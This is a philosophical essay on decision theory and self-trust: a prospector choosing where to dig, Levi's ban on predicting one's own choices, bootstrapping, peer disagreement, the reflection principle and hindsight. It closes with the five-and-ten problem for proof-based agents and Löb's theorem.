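| 100% | 67.9% | 3.21 | 13.57 |

The prospector's tipping point is a credence of about 49% that he will dig at b. Below that, he leans towards a, which lowers his credence in gold at b and makes him lean further. Above it, the same process leads him to b. Mary ends up at 1/4 wherever she starts, but where the prospector ends up depends on where he starts. If he starts at 14%, based on his record, he digs at a. If he reasons that being undecided makes him 50% likely to choose either site, he digs at b, even though he has smelled nothing.

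Wedgwood's theory was designed for Egan's cases, but it too can go wrong here. It keeps EDT's conditional probabilities but counts only how the options compare within each state of the world, not how good or bad the state itself is. This gives the answers Wedgwood wants for Newcomb's problem and for Paul. For the prospector, the answer depends on the standard against which each site is compared. If the standard is the average of the two sites in each state, b scores 5.18 and a scores 4.91, so the prospector's confidence in his own judgement again leads him to choose b. If the standard is the better site in each state, so that the scores measure expected shortfalls, a scores −0.12 and b scores −3.21, which favours a.

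### Which credences to use

The prospector who started at 50% made his mistake before he began deliberating. He knew that gold lay at b on one day in ten. If he also accepts the figures of 67.9% and 0.6%, he must think he is 14% likely to go to b, the only figure that gives 10% overall. By starting at 50%, he raised the probability of gold at b to 34.2% without any evidence about gold.

The cause of any later change in his confidence matters too. Suppose his daughter offers him 50 to dig at b. He becomes almost certain to go there, but that doesn't make the gold any more likely to be there. The figure of 67.9% comes from days when he chose partly by his nose, so it doesn't apply to a day when he chooses because of a bribe or excitement about the bigger prize. In the table, every shift towards b was counted as if the gold had caused it.

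CDT should therefore use the credences an agent has when he chooses, based on everything he knows that bears on the facts. That includes his inclination towards an option, if the facts may have produced it. He should not suppose that he takes the option he is evaluating, or count any change of confidence that comes only from comparing the options, because the gold is in the same place whichever site he digs. If he values b with odds that presuppose he has chosen b, he estimates what digging there brings on the days he chooses it, but he needs to know what it would bring today.

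Under this rule, what Mary should do depends on how the lesion works. If it produces an urge to shoot, she should check for the urge, adjust her credence, and then calculate. A leaning that comes only from the calculation is no further evidence, so if her credence is still below 1/4, she should shoot. If the lesion also affects the decisions people reach by calculating, her leaning is evidence whatever its source, and Joyce's procedure is right. Egan can stipulate the second kind of lesion, and then the unequal regrets remain an objection to CDT.

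Kment discusses a different objection, which relies on determinism. In a bet devised by Arif Ahmed, an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature settle everything she does. If she raises her arm, she wins $10 if they settled that she wouldn't raise it, and loses $1 if they settled that she would. If she keeps it down, she wins $1 if they settled that she wouldn't raise it, and loses $10 if they settled that she would. Raising it pays $9 more either way, so CDT recommends raising it. But she is certain that she will lose $1 if she raises it and win $1 if she doesn't.

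Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep her arm down, and proposes that agents consider only pasts in which they could perform the act they are evaluating. On this proposal, someone certain that facts beyond her influence determine her act should follow EDT, someone certain that they don't should follow CDT, and anyone in between should take a weighted average of the two. A prospector who believed in determinism would then use the conditional values again, and if he took them from his record, he would dig at b. To avoid that, he would need the tickle defence.

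## Being certain that one will choose well

Suppose the prospector loses his sense of smell. He still weighs evidence well, and he is certain that he will dig wherever his evidence favours. At odds of 9 to 1, site a is worth 9 and site b is worth 2, so he is certain that he will dig at a, and the probability that he will dig at b is zero.

He ruled out b because it was worse than a, but having done so, he can no longer use EDT to compare the two sites. Calculating the chance of gold at b, given that he digs there, now means dividing zero by zero, which is undefined.

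The prospector who was 100% sure of his nose didn't have this problem. He expected to find the gold wherever it was, so he thought there was a 10% chance that he would go to b, and he could divide by that probability. He was certain of his tracking competence, whereas a man with no sense of smell can be certain only of his expected-value competence. Nobody who accepts the 9 to 1 odds can be certain of both, because he would be sure that he will dig at a and that he will dig where the gold is. He would then have to be sure that the gold is at a, which he thinks is only 90% likely.

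### Filling in the missing number

The prospector could allow for a tiny chance of digging at b by accident. Game theorists make a similar allowance in a trembling-hand equilibrium, where, as Hájek explains in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, each player has a negligible probability of making an unintended move. The probability of digging at b is then no longer zero, so the prospector can divide by it, but the result depends on what would cause the accident.

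| When he digs at b by accident | Chance of gold at b, given that he digs there | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often wherever the gold is | 10% | 2.00 |
| 19 times as often when the gold is at b, because a trace of his sense of smell remains | 67.9% | 13.57 |
| Only when the gold is at a | 0% | 0.00 |

These figures are the same whether he has such an accident one day in a thousand or one day in a billion, because the rate cancels out in the division. Site a is worth about 9 in either case. So if a trace of his sense of smell remains, he should dig at b according to EDT, even though he is almost certain to dig at a.

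The prospector could instead treat conditional probabilities as basic rather than derive them by division. Hájek has long argued for this. For example, the probability of any proposition given itself should be 1, even for someone who has no view about how likely the proposition is. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, also allows that someone can have a probability conditional on an act he gives no chance of happening. The prospector may then say that gold at b is 10% likely given that he digs there, but 67.9% would be equally consistent with the rules of probability.

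Under CDT he has no gap to fill. He multiplies the prize at b by the 10% he already has, and gets 2.

### Levi's case against predicting one's own choice

Isaac Levi held that someone who is still deciding should have no credence about which option he will choose, a restriction with a close relative in the rules that keep some formal agents from proving their own choices. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, bases the argument on a bet. Suppose someone offers the prospector a bet that costs 4 and pays 5 if he digs at a. He then has four options, with these values:

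| | Takes the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Digs at a | 10 | 9 |
| Digs at b | −2 | 2 |

The prospector does best by taking the bet and digging at a. He would gain at any price below 5 and lose nothing at 5, so he should be willing to pay up to the full 5. A common measure of someone's credence is the highest price he would pay for a bet, divided by what the bet pays. By this measure, the prospector is certain that he will dig at a.

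Levi also holds that an option must be a *serious possibility* for the person choosing, meaning that he isn't certain he won't take it. So if the prospector is certain that he will dig at a, digging at b isn't one of his options. The same reasoning applies to anyone who prefers one option to another, so the only options open to an agent would be acceptable ones. Principles of choice are supposed to rule out some of an agent's options, but there would never be any to rule out. Levi calls this "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". He avoids it by denying that agents should have credences about their options.

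Levi's *weak thesis* is that every option must be a serious possibility. Rabinowicz had stated a stricter version, that a person making a choice never gives an option a probability of 0 or 1. Levi objects that a probability of 1 isn't the same as certainty. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads will settle at one half with probability 1, but it might not. An option could likewise have probability 0 and still be a serious possibility.

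Levi's *strong thesis* is that a person who is choosing should have no credence about which option he will take, except that he will take one of them. The thesis applies only to the choice he is making now, so the prospector can still predict where he will dig next Tuesday. Levi does not claim that credences about present options are incoherent. An agent could have them if he never used them to calculate expected values, but then they would not help him decide.

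Hájek replies that rational agents "need not be smug", meaning that they need not be certain that they are rational. Their evidence about themselves usually leaves some doubt, and they might lapse before they choose. Levi derives the certainty from the rule that bets measure credences rather than assuming it, so an objector has to say what is wrong with the bet.

### What a bet on one's own act measures

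Rabinowicz objects that although the prospector would pay 4.99 for the bet combined with digging at a, he might not pay that much for the bet alone. He compares the prospector to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle who is ready to change lanes and accelerate at the same time. If the motorist doubted that he would change lanes, he wouldn't be ready to accelerate. Similarly, if the prospector thought there was a 10% chance that he would end up at b, the bet would be worth only 4.50 to him, and he shouldn't pay 4.99 for it.

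In 2007 Levi replied that Rabinowicz had described a different case. Levi argued that taking the bet and digging at a is a single option, and that an option is something the prospector can carry out if he chooses it. If he chooses to do both, he has no reason to doubt that he will dig at a. If he could choose only whether to take the bet, and had no control over where he dug, his credence that he would dig at a could be whatever his evidence supported.

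Levi is right that the prospector can choose the combination, but this is why we learn little about his beliefs from the price. He will pay up to 5 because he can make sure of winning and wants to dig at a anyway. Levi accepts that the price doesn't measure a degree of belief here, and concludes that the prospector should have no such degree of belief. Rabinowicz concludes instead that bets can't measure every degree of belief.

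An example from Hájek supports Rabinowicz. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying. He is confident without the bet, but being offered it would destroy the confidence it was supposed to measure. Joyce also objected in 2002 that Levi's argument relied on a flawed way of measuring belief.

A bet on one's own act can also give one a reason to perform it, as Wolfgang Spohn pointed out in 1977. A bet that costs 10 and pays 18 if the prospector digs at b would gain him 8, which is more than the 7 he gives up by leaving a, so he takes the bet and goes to b. He refuses a bet that costs 5 and pays 9, because it would gain him only 4. The price is the same share of the payout in both bets, so his decisions don't reveal a credence. Spohn took this as a reason to deny that people have credences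 about their own acts, but it may only be a reason to measure them differently.

To do this, Rabinowicz suggests that the prospector promise to bet at a stated price without knowing whether he will have to buy or sell the bet, so that the promise gives him no reason to prefer either site. Suppose he is 86% confident that he will dig at a, and the bet pays 10 if he does. At a price of 8, buying the bet is worth 0.60 to him and selling it is worth −0.60. If he judges the promise by its worse side, he will accept only a price of 8.60, at which both sides are worth zero. Dividing that price by 10 gives his credence. Rabinowicz admits that this would rarely work in practice, because any hint about whether the prospector would be buying or selling would give him a motive to dig at one of the sites.

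### Deciding what one already expects to do

Even if the prospector is certain that he will dig at a, he can still dig at b. Hájek points out that a diner who is certain that she will choose the red wine can still choose the white. Levi can reply that he calls an option "available" only if the agent's beliefs leave it open, and that b is no longer available in that sense. But then the result is much less alarming than he suggests. The prospector ruled out b by working out that it was worth 2, so the principles of choice had an option to exclude before he became certain.

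Hájek adds that an agent may be certain that it will choose rationally and still need to work out which option is rational. If an ideal agent saw the answer at once, it would have nothing to deliberate about, and Levi's slogan should then be "rationality crowds out deliberation".

In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, Hieronymi (2026) argues that people can decide to do something they are already certain they will do. Suppose a close friend tells you that you will decide to adopt a child, and you trust her judgement enough to be certain of it. You still haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to. You can come to see them that way, and decide, without forgetting her prediction.

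For Hieronymi, a decision is pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on it, however uncertain the outcome is. If a genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever a patient does, the patient can't usefully decide whether it will. But if you are certain to adopt a child, the adoption still depends entirely on your decision. Hieronymi also argues that predicting and deciding answer different questions. A friend's knowledge of your character bears on whether you will adopt, while a child's need for a home bears on whether to adopt. Even overwhelming evidence that you will adopt is not a decision to do so.

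Most people are uncertain what they will do while they are deliberating, and Hájek sees no reason why they shouldn't express that uncertainty as a probability. A diner can think she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and much less likely to drink a shot of petrol. Rabinowicz notes that such credences can also save effort, because there is little point in thinking hard about an option that looks poor and that one is unlikely to choose.

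Levi's ban would also rule out some credences about things other than one's own choices. In one of Hájek's examples, a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. Under the ban, he could not have a credence about whether she will be worried, since his credence that she will be would have to equal his credence that he will go to Iraq.

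### How much of the dispute is about words

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply that such gaps are ordinary. In their example, Miss Marple is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She finds new evidence at lunch and spends the afternoon thinking it over. Reporting her credence as 75% that afternoon would be misleading, but she hasn't arrived at a new one. We can say that she keeps the old credence until she finishes, or that her credence is suspended, and the choice is largely a matter of terminology.

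Liu and Price also think Levi's thesis contains a deeper truth. Someone who asks himself whether he believes it is raining normally just considers whether it is raining. Similarly, someone who asks himself what he is about to do normally considers what to do. Liu and Price imagine the owner of a bed and breakfast asking a guest whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. While the guest is still deciding, he can answer the second question only by making the decision.

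This dispute is only partly about words. Liu and Price hold that a person can't, while deciding, base a credence about her choice on evidence as an observer would. But Hieronymi describes someone who is certain what she will decide because a friend has told her, and who stays certain while she makes up her mind.

The disagreement between Levi and Joyce seems to be mostly verbal. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, point out that Joyce counts a partly formed intention as a kind of belief, so he says that while people are deciding, they have beliefs about what they will do. But Joyce also holds that while a rational agent deliberates, she may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. He and Levi therefore agree that the prospector shouldn't treat his belief that he is likely to go to b as a reason to go there.

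The professor doesn't make that mistake either. He can believe that he would slash his tyres only for a good reason while ignoring all evidence about how likely he is to do it.

### Virtual options

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) separates deciding from predicting by redefining an agent's options. For example, a robot can send its motors a command that normally moves it left, but it may stay where it is if the floor is slippery or a glass wall is in the way. "Move left" can't be its option, since it can't be sure of moving. Schwarz instead represents each command by a tag in the robot's probability model. The tag doesn't describe a movement or anything else in the world. The robot might learn that when it chooses a certain tag, it moves left 80% of the time and stays put 20%.

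Schwarz calls such options "virtual" and thinks people's options should be modelled the same way. A marksman adjusting his aim is in effect choosing among thousands of slightly different positions of his joints, most of which he couldn't describe. Choosing a tag makes an agent certain of the tag but not of any fact about the world, so the agent never has to treat its decision as conclusive evidence that it will succeed.

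The prospector can still go wrong with virtual options. Suppose he regains his sense of smell and has a tag that he chooses when he sets out for b. Schwarz says that agents need to learn what tends to go with each tag, since otherwise they would have no basis for choosing. If he learns this from his record, he will find that there was gold at b on 67.9% of the days when he chose that tag. So he will value it at about 13.57, the same misleading figure as before.

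To get the right answer, he has to learn separately what choosing the tag leads to on days when the gold is at b and on days when it is at a. He can then weight the results by today's odds of 9 to 1, which gives 2. Schwarz notes that designers of artificial agents commonly use a model of this form, which gives the probability of each new state of the world given the present state and a command, but he leaves open whether virtual options justify treating choices as interventions.

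### What the ban leaves in place

Levi's strong thesis seemed to block step 2 of the professor's argument, but it does so only if the professor has to calculate the conditional probability by division. Levi still uses conditional probabilities. He says the theories his ban allows rank options by the probabilities of their consequences given those options, and assign the same expected values to acts as EDT does.

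Levi's ban on credences about one's own choices can make things worse for a prospector who has his nose back. His three figures for the chance of gold at b (10% overall, 67.9% if he digs there and 0.6% if he digs at a) together imply a 14% chance that he will dig there. The ban rules out that credence, so he must give up at least one of the figures. According to Rabinowicz, the strong thesis extends to every event whose probability depends on the choice. That includes the gold's being at b, so he must give up the 10%. He will still dig at b on the basis of the other two figures, and he no longer has the one that might have given him a reason not to.

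Levi could reply as he does about Newcomb's problem. The predictor's accuracy is the probability that the agent takes one box, given that the predictor expected it. To find the probability that the predictor expected it, given that she takes one box, she also needs to know how likely the predictor was to expect it. But she could use these figures to work out how likely she is to take one box, so Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. The prospector's trust in his nose has the same form, since he believes that he goes to b 95% of the time when the gold is there. To get from this to 67.9%, he has to use the 10% odds, which commits him to a credence about his own choice, so the ban rules out the calculation.

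But he doesn't need to make it. He can look up the 140 days when he went to b and count the 95 on which he found gold. He can do this without any view about how likely he is to go to b today. People probably know their own competence mostly through success rates of this kind, so the ban gives them little protection.

Hieronymi's distinction between the two questions doesn't protect the prospector either. Gold at b would be a reason to dig there, so evidence about the gold bears on both whether to dig there and what he will find. He still needs a rule like Bonanno's, which keeps the chance of gold at b at 10% whichever site he imagines choosing. Leonard Savage's theory also keeps the probabilities of the facts independent of the act, and it values the sites at 9 and 2. Levi considers that theory compatible with the ban, but the prospector could follow the same rule while being 86% confident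 that he will dig at a. If he obeys the ban without the rule, he can't say how likely he is to dig at b, but he can still treat digging there as a sign of gold.

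## Judging one's past choices

The prospector finds a logbook from the years when his nose worked. For one day in March he wrote only that he dug at b, and he can't remember what he smelled that morning or what he found. He should now be 67.9% confident that there was gold at b, as his daughter would have been if she had watched him set off. It was a mistake to reason this way on a morning with no scent, about a dig he was only considering. But this time he did go to b, and he may well have smelled something.

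### When a past choice is good evidence

A baker has bought flour from the same mill for twelve years. Her files contain the contract and the name of the only other mill she considered, but she has forgotten why she preferred this one. She is 90% confident that she is a competent buyer, meaning one who picks the better of two suppliers 95% of the time. If she isn't, she thinks she picks the better one only half the time. With nothing else to go on, she should estimate a 90.5% chance that she picked the better mill (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5). This gives her a decent reason not to spend a week testing flour again.

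Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, describes a detective who works out from clues that Professor Plum committed a murder. Years later, the detective has forgotten both the clues and the conclusion, and he reads in his old diary that it was Plum. Barnett thinks the detective is now in the same position as the police chief who once had to take his word for it. As long as the detective remembered his conclusion, his reasons for believing it were still the clues, but to believe the diary he needs reasons to think that whoever wrote it was reliable.

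The baker also needs reasons to think that her younger self was a good judge of flour. It isn't enough that she was one. Barnett imagines two informants, Sherlock, who is reliable, and Clouseau, who isn't. A listener with no evidence about which is which would be irrational to believe one and not the other. Some philosophers, including David Owens and Frederick Schmitt, hold that an informant's good reasons can justify the listener's belief anyway. But suppose the baker signed one old contract after a month of tests and another without any, and can't remember which is which. She has no basis for trusting one more than the other.

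Barnett leaves open whether trust in an informant must rest on evidence or can be a reasonable default. The baker has evidence, because an accountant once compared some of her other purchases with what the rejected suppliers would have delivered. It matters that these were other purchases, because if her confidence in herself came from assuming that she chose the right mill, she couldn't use it to show that she did.

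Her younger self also has to have known something she doesn't know now. She learns nothing more from the contract if she chose the mill from a price list that is still in the file, because she can read the list again. But if she chose it after baking with both flours, the contract is her only remaining evidence of how the loaves compared.

The baker may also know things now that she didn't know then, for instance that the old miller retired last spring. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) describes a weather forecaster who gives rain a 5% chance, unaware that you have secretly seeded the clouds. Instead of her 5%, you should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, which Elga calls treating her as a guru. The baker should likewise ask which mill she would have picked if she had known that the miller would retire.

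Finally, she should count the evidence only once. Suppose she finds her notes on the loaves, and they make it 90% likely that this mill was the better one. If she based her choice on those loaves alone, she should stay at 90%. If she treats the notes and the choice as separate pieces of evidence, she will reach nearly 99%. Similarly, her original choice and the eleven contract renewals count as a single decision if she renewed each January because she had chosen the mill before.

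### Ten successes that nobody observed

The baker reviews ten old contracts, each with a supplier she chose over one alternative. For each one, she reasons that she is a competent buyer, so she must have chosen well, and ticks it. She then looks at the ten ticks and concludes that she has an excellent record.

Her credence that she is competent should stay at 0.9, because she hasn't seen how any of the ten choices turned out. She would have made the same ten ticks even if she had always chosen her suppliers badly. Observing ten right choices would be strong evidence of competence, since each is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 times as likely if she is competent as if she isn't. Her odds of being competent would rise from 9:1 to about 5,518:1 (9 × 1.9¹⁰), and her credence from 0.9 to about 0.9998.

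Marking her choices more cautiously doesn't help. If she allows for her doubts by counting each choice as 0.905 of a success and 0.095 of a failure, and multiplies the odds to match, she still ends up at about 0.997. She should instead work out the credence she would have after each possible record of successes and failures, then average these, weighted by how likely she thinks each record is. The average is exactly 0.9.

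Epistemologists call this kind of reasoning *bootstrapping*. The standard example comes from Jonathan Vogel (2000), and Titelbaum goes through it step by step in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. She sees that it reads "full", believes the tank is full, and infers that the gauge is right this time. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel used the example to argue against *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge happens to be reliable, so reliabilism counts each of her beliefs about the tank as justified, and her conclusion seems to follow from them.

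If Roxanne knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, she can reach the same conclusion from one reading, so the problem does not depend on generalizing from many readings. Stewart Cohen argues that it affects any theory that lets people gain justified beliefs from a source without first being justified in thinking it reliable. A theory that requires this justification first avoids the problem, but then people need a reason to trust their eyes before they have learned anything by looking. Some philosophers reply that people have such a reason *a priori*, independently of experience. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no solution seems completely satisfactory.

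It is also hard to say exactly what Roxanne does wrong. She uses the gauge to vouch for itself, but Titelbaum doubts that circles of this sort are always vicious, since some of our justification for trusting perception seems to come from past perceptions. He objects instead that her investigation is *no-lose*. An investigation of a claim is no-lose if three things hold before it begins:

1. The investigator isn't yet justified in believing the claim.
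2. She knows that the investigation won't justify her in rejecting it.
3. She knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that the jester Giacomo is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to describe his conquests truthfully if the rumour is true and to invent convincing ones if it isn't, then listens to his stories all evening. Even if every story is true, it would be absurd for the king to conclude from them that the rumour is right, because he had arranged to hear such stories either way. The baker doesn't quite fit the definition, because she starts with some justification for thinking herself competent. But she too knew she would hear nothing to the contrary.

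Other philosophers diagnose the problem with bootstrapping differently. Michael Cohen (2025), in *Perfect‐Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning*, traces one defect to a misuse of perfect recall, roughly the principle that people retain what they have learned, though he claims to explain away only some aspects of bootstrapping. Jonathan Weisberg wanted to reject a whole type of reasoning used in the bootstrapping argument against reliabilism. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, reply that rejecting all such reasoning goes too far and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the argument.

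The baker's mistake is easier to identify than Roxanne's because the baker starts with a definite credence. Her 90.5% confidence that a given choice was right already includes her 90% confidence in herself, so when she uses the 90.5% to raise the 90%, she counts her confidence in herself twice. Epistemologists can agree on this even if they disagree about what entitles her to the 90%.

### Judging oneself against a friend

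Elga uses bootstrapping to argue that when you disagree with someone you considered equally reliable, you should give the two opinions equal weight. Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race, and beforehand you think that if you disagree about the winner, each of you is equally likely to be wrong. You become confident that horse A won, and she becomes equally confident that horse B did. If you could reasonably be 70% sure that you were right, then after many such disagreements you could be almost certain that you had the better record, and so were the better judge. Elga finds it absurd that you could conclude this without ever finding out who won a race.

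The weight you give each person's answer can change with the circumstances. If you knew beforehand that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, you may favour your own answer on a hot day. If you split a modest restaurant bill and get $28 each while she gets $280, you may also favour yours, because you would have said in advance that an answer that seems insane to you is probably wrong. Neither reason depends on how you worked out your answer.

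Thomas Kelly has argued, against Elga's equal weight view, that whoever in fact judged the evidence correctly may stick to that judgement. Elga replies that even if you really have judged the races better than your friend, comparing your answers with your friend's gives you no evidence that you have. Another objection to the equal weight view is that it would leave people with no convictions about anything their clever friends dispute. In *More hope for conciliationism*, Justin (2025) defends a view like Elga's against recent attacks, using an example of two copy-editors with similar track records.

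The same argument applies to disagreements with one's past self. If the baker looks through her contracts and decides that four of the ten suppliers were poor choices, she may feel wiser, but the disagreement alone doesn't show that her judgement has improved. She is assuming that her present opinions are the right ones. Her younger self, who had seen the samples, could have made the same assumption about her own opinions and judged the present ones wrong. To know that her judgement has improved, the baker needs other evidence, such as how those four suppliers' goods performed.

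### Trusting a later self

Self-trust can also point forwards. Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*, from 1984, requires people to defer to the opinions they will later have. In symbols,

P(H | tomorrow my credence in H will be x) = x.

If you assume that tomorrow you will give rain a 25% chance, you should give it a 25% chance now. The idea is that tomorrow you will normally know everything you know today and more.

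This is another way to see what is wrong with the ten ticks. Before the baker opens the folder, she can predict that she will close it with a credence of 0.9998. If going through the folder were a way of learning something, then under the principle she should adopt that credence now, without opening the folder. She can't predict the result of a real check. Suppose she finds out whether one of the choices was right. There is a 90.5% chance that it was, which would raise her credence in her competence to 0.945, and a 9.5% chance that it wasn't, which would lower it to 0.474. The average of these two credences, weighted by their chances, is 0.9, her current credence.

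The reflection principle has some well-known exceptions. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that most of the critics' examples resemble Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens. In an example from David Christensen that Elga retells, Bob expects to be drunk at midnight and confident that he can drive perfectly. He shouldn't share that confidence now. Similarly, the baker shouldn't share tonight's confidence of 0.9998 if she foresees that the ticks will mislead her.

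Forgetting is another reason not to simply adopt the beliefs one expects to have later. Joe had sushi for breakfast and expects to have no idea of this in a year, but he has no reason to doubt it today. Elga treats this like the case of the seeded clouds, so Joe should believe what his later self would believe if it still had his present memories. The rule needs a further change for people who lose track of time. Someone without a watch is 50% confident that a train will come, and knows that if it does, it will come in exactly an hour. After 55 minutes with no train, he will suspect that the hour is already up, and his confidence may have dropped to 40%. He can foresee this drop, but he shouldn't start at 40% because of it. He should ask what he would believe after 55 minutes if he knew how long he had waited.

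*A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) describes van Fraassen's principle as being about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general. Drunkenness and forgetting aren't favourable changes, so arguably the principle never applied to them. In practice, though, a person can't always tell in advance whether a change will be favourable.

### What a bad outcome shows

The prospector who has lost his sense of smell digs at a, because the odds are 9 to 1 in its favor, and finds nothing. He still made the right decision. Even the best decision open to him fails one day in ten. A critic who says he should have gone to b is using information the prospector didn't have. Psychologists call this mistake *hindsight bias*, the tendency to exaggerate how much people could have foreseen.

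Bronfman, in *Rationality in Hindsight*, argues that an outcome is nevertheless often some evidence about whether it was reasonable to expect it. A fictional basketball star called LeBron Jones is about to announce whether he will stay in Cleveland or move to Miami. You consider the salaries, the fans and the chances of a championship, and decide that your evidence favours Cleveland, though you admit that you may have weighed it badly. He chooses Miami. Bronfman's argument, applied to this case, goes as follows:

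1. It is reasonable to be more confident that he will stay if you assume that your evidence supports expecting it than if you assume that it doesn't.
2. In general, if a result is more likely on a hypothesis than on its negation, then observing the result is evidence for the hypothesis.
3. There is no special reason to exempt hypotheses about what it is reasonable to expect.
4. So his leaving is some evidence that it wasn't reasonable to expect him to stay.

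Bronfman supports the first premise by comparing good reasoning to an expert. If a skilled lawyer has read the same documents as you and thinks a ruling is legal, learning her opinion should make you more confident that it is. Learning that ideal reasoning would reach the same conclusion should raise your confidence at least as much.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect might be. Suppose you were 80% sure that your evidence supported a 70% chance of his staying in Cleveland, and thought that if you had misread it, it supported only a 40% chance. He then had a 30% chance of leaving if you had read the evidence correctly and a 60% chance if you hadn't. After the announcement that he was leaving, you should be only 67% sure that you had read it correctly.

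Good evidence is sometimes misleading, and Bronfman accepts that this may have been such a case, but he thinks the outcome still counts as evidence. He compares it to a coin that is either fair or has heads on both sides, and that lands heads ten times in a row. Someone who was 99.99% sure beforehand that the coin was fair should still be about 91% sure, but the ten heads are some evidence that it isn't.

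Another reply is that it is unfair to criticise people using information they couldn't have had. In response, Bronfman gives the example of a diner who tells a friend that he should have resisted the cherry cake, without mentioning that she can't stand cherries. Her criticism may be correct, even though it is unfair of her to sound superior. Similarly, a critic who knows the outcome may be right that there was a better way to reason, but she should admit that she might have reasoned just as badly without that knowledge.

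Bronfman allows for exceptions. On a sinking ship, good evidence that the liferaft will reach the shore may lead everyone to climb in, which makes the raft slightly less likely to reach it. If that effect were strong enough, the first premise would fail. The argument also requires some doubt about what the evidence supported. The prospector has no such doubt because he knows that the gold is at spot *a* on nine days in ten, so an empty hole is no evidence that he reasoned badly. If he had worked out those odds himself from a geologist's map, an empty hole would be some evidence that he had misread the map.

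How much a failure counts against someone's competence therefore depends on the kind of competence. The baker claims tracking competence, and one wrong choice cuts her credence in it from 0.9 to 0.474. If she claimed only to weigh her evidence well, a wrong choice would count against that claim only to the extent that she might have misjudged what the evidence supported.

### Checks that can come out badly

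Roxanne could check her gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. Similarly, to check her choice of mill, the baker has to find out what the rejected mill would have sold her, perhaps by asking another baker who bought from it that year. Finding that her own flour was bad isn't enough, because a wet harvest may have ruined both mills' flour, and she may still have chosen the better one.

Suppose she does this for all ten contracts, and picks them before looking up any results so that she can't leave out the embarrassing ones. If her credence that she is a competent buyer starts at 0.9, the results should then change it as follows.

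| Wrong choices out of ten | Credence that she is competent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9998 |
| 1 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.04 |

The top row shows the figure the baker reached with her ticks, but now she could have ended up in any of the other rows. Titelbaum suggests that a check may be independent partly because the person would be able to notice if it went against her. For decisions she is making now, the baker can write down what she expects before the results come in, which makes it harder to persuade herself later that she expected something else. She can also bake with both flours and have a colleague taste the bread without knowing which is which. She still has to trust the colleague's palate, but he could prefer the loaf made with flour from the mill she turned down.

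## Agents that prove theorems about their own choices

The baker could correct a mistaken opinion of the mill she turned down by asking someone who bought flour there. A computer program that chooses by logical proof can get stuck with a mistaken opinion of an option, because the opinion keeps it from ever taking that option and learning otherwise. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant show how this happens with an easy decision, in which an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill.

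### The five-and-ten problem

Two short programs describe the case: A, the agent, and U, the universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. Each program can refer to its own code and the other's.

```
A:  search for a proof of a sentence of the form
      "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y"
    if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
    otherwise return 10

U:  if A = 10, return 10
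    if A = 5, return 5
```

The agent takes the $10 by default and gives it up only if it finds a proof that it would get more by taking the $5. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always finds one and takes the $5.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable". Then

□(□P → P) → □P.

In words, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant wrote their survey, cites the theorem in many of its papers. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the theorem matters whenever an algorithm has to treat its own output as part of the world.

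The usual proof relies on a sentence S that amounts to "if S is provable, then P is true". Suppose the system can prove S. It can then check that proof and so prove that S is provable, and from these two results it gets P. So if S is provable, P is provable. By assumption, the system can also prove that if P is provable, P is true. It therefore proves that if S is provable, P is true. That statement is S itself, so the system has proved S, and P follows.

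To apply this to the agent, let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof that ranks the $5 above the $10, so the agent returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half is true as well, because classical logic counts a conditional as true whenever its if-clause is false.
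5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. The agent's proof system has both programs and can go through steps 1 to 5 itself, so it can prove that P is true if P is provable.
7. By Löb's theorem, it can prove P.
8. The search finds the proof, and the agent takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Every step is valid, and the agent can prove that it gets nothing if it takes the $10. It can also prove from the code for U that it gets $10 if it takes the $10. The two results are consistent because both are true of an agent that doesn't take the $10. Bonanno used the same kind of conditional for his poker players without this problem, but he assumed that a deliberating agent regards every available act as possible, whereas this agent can work out that it won't take the $10.

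The order in which the agent searches for proofs can protect it from spurious ones. Suppose it has no default and acts on the first proof it finds of what taking each bill would yield. If it tries short proofs first, it soon proves that each bill pays its face value, and it takes the $10. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the universe is harder to predict. If someone replaces U with a complicated program that does the same thing, the shortest proof may be one that relies on the agent's own behaviour and doesn't analyse the complications.

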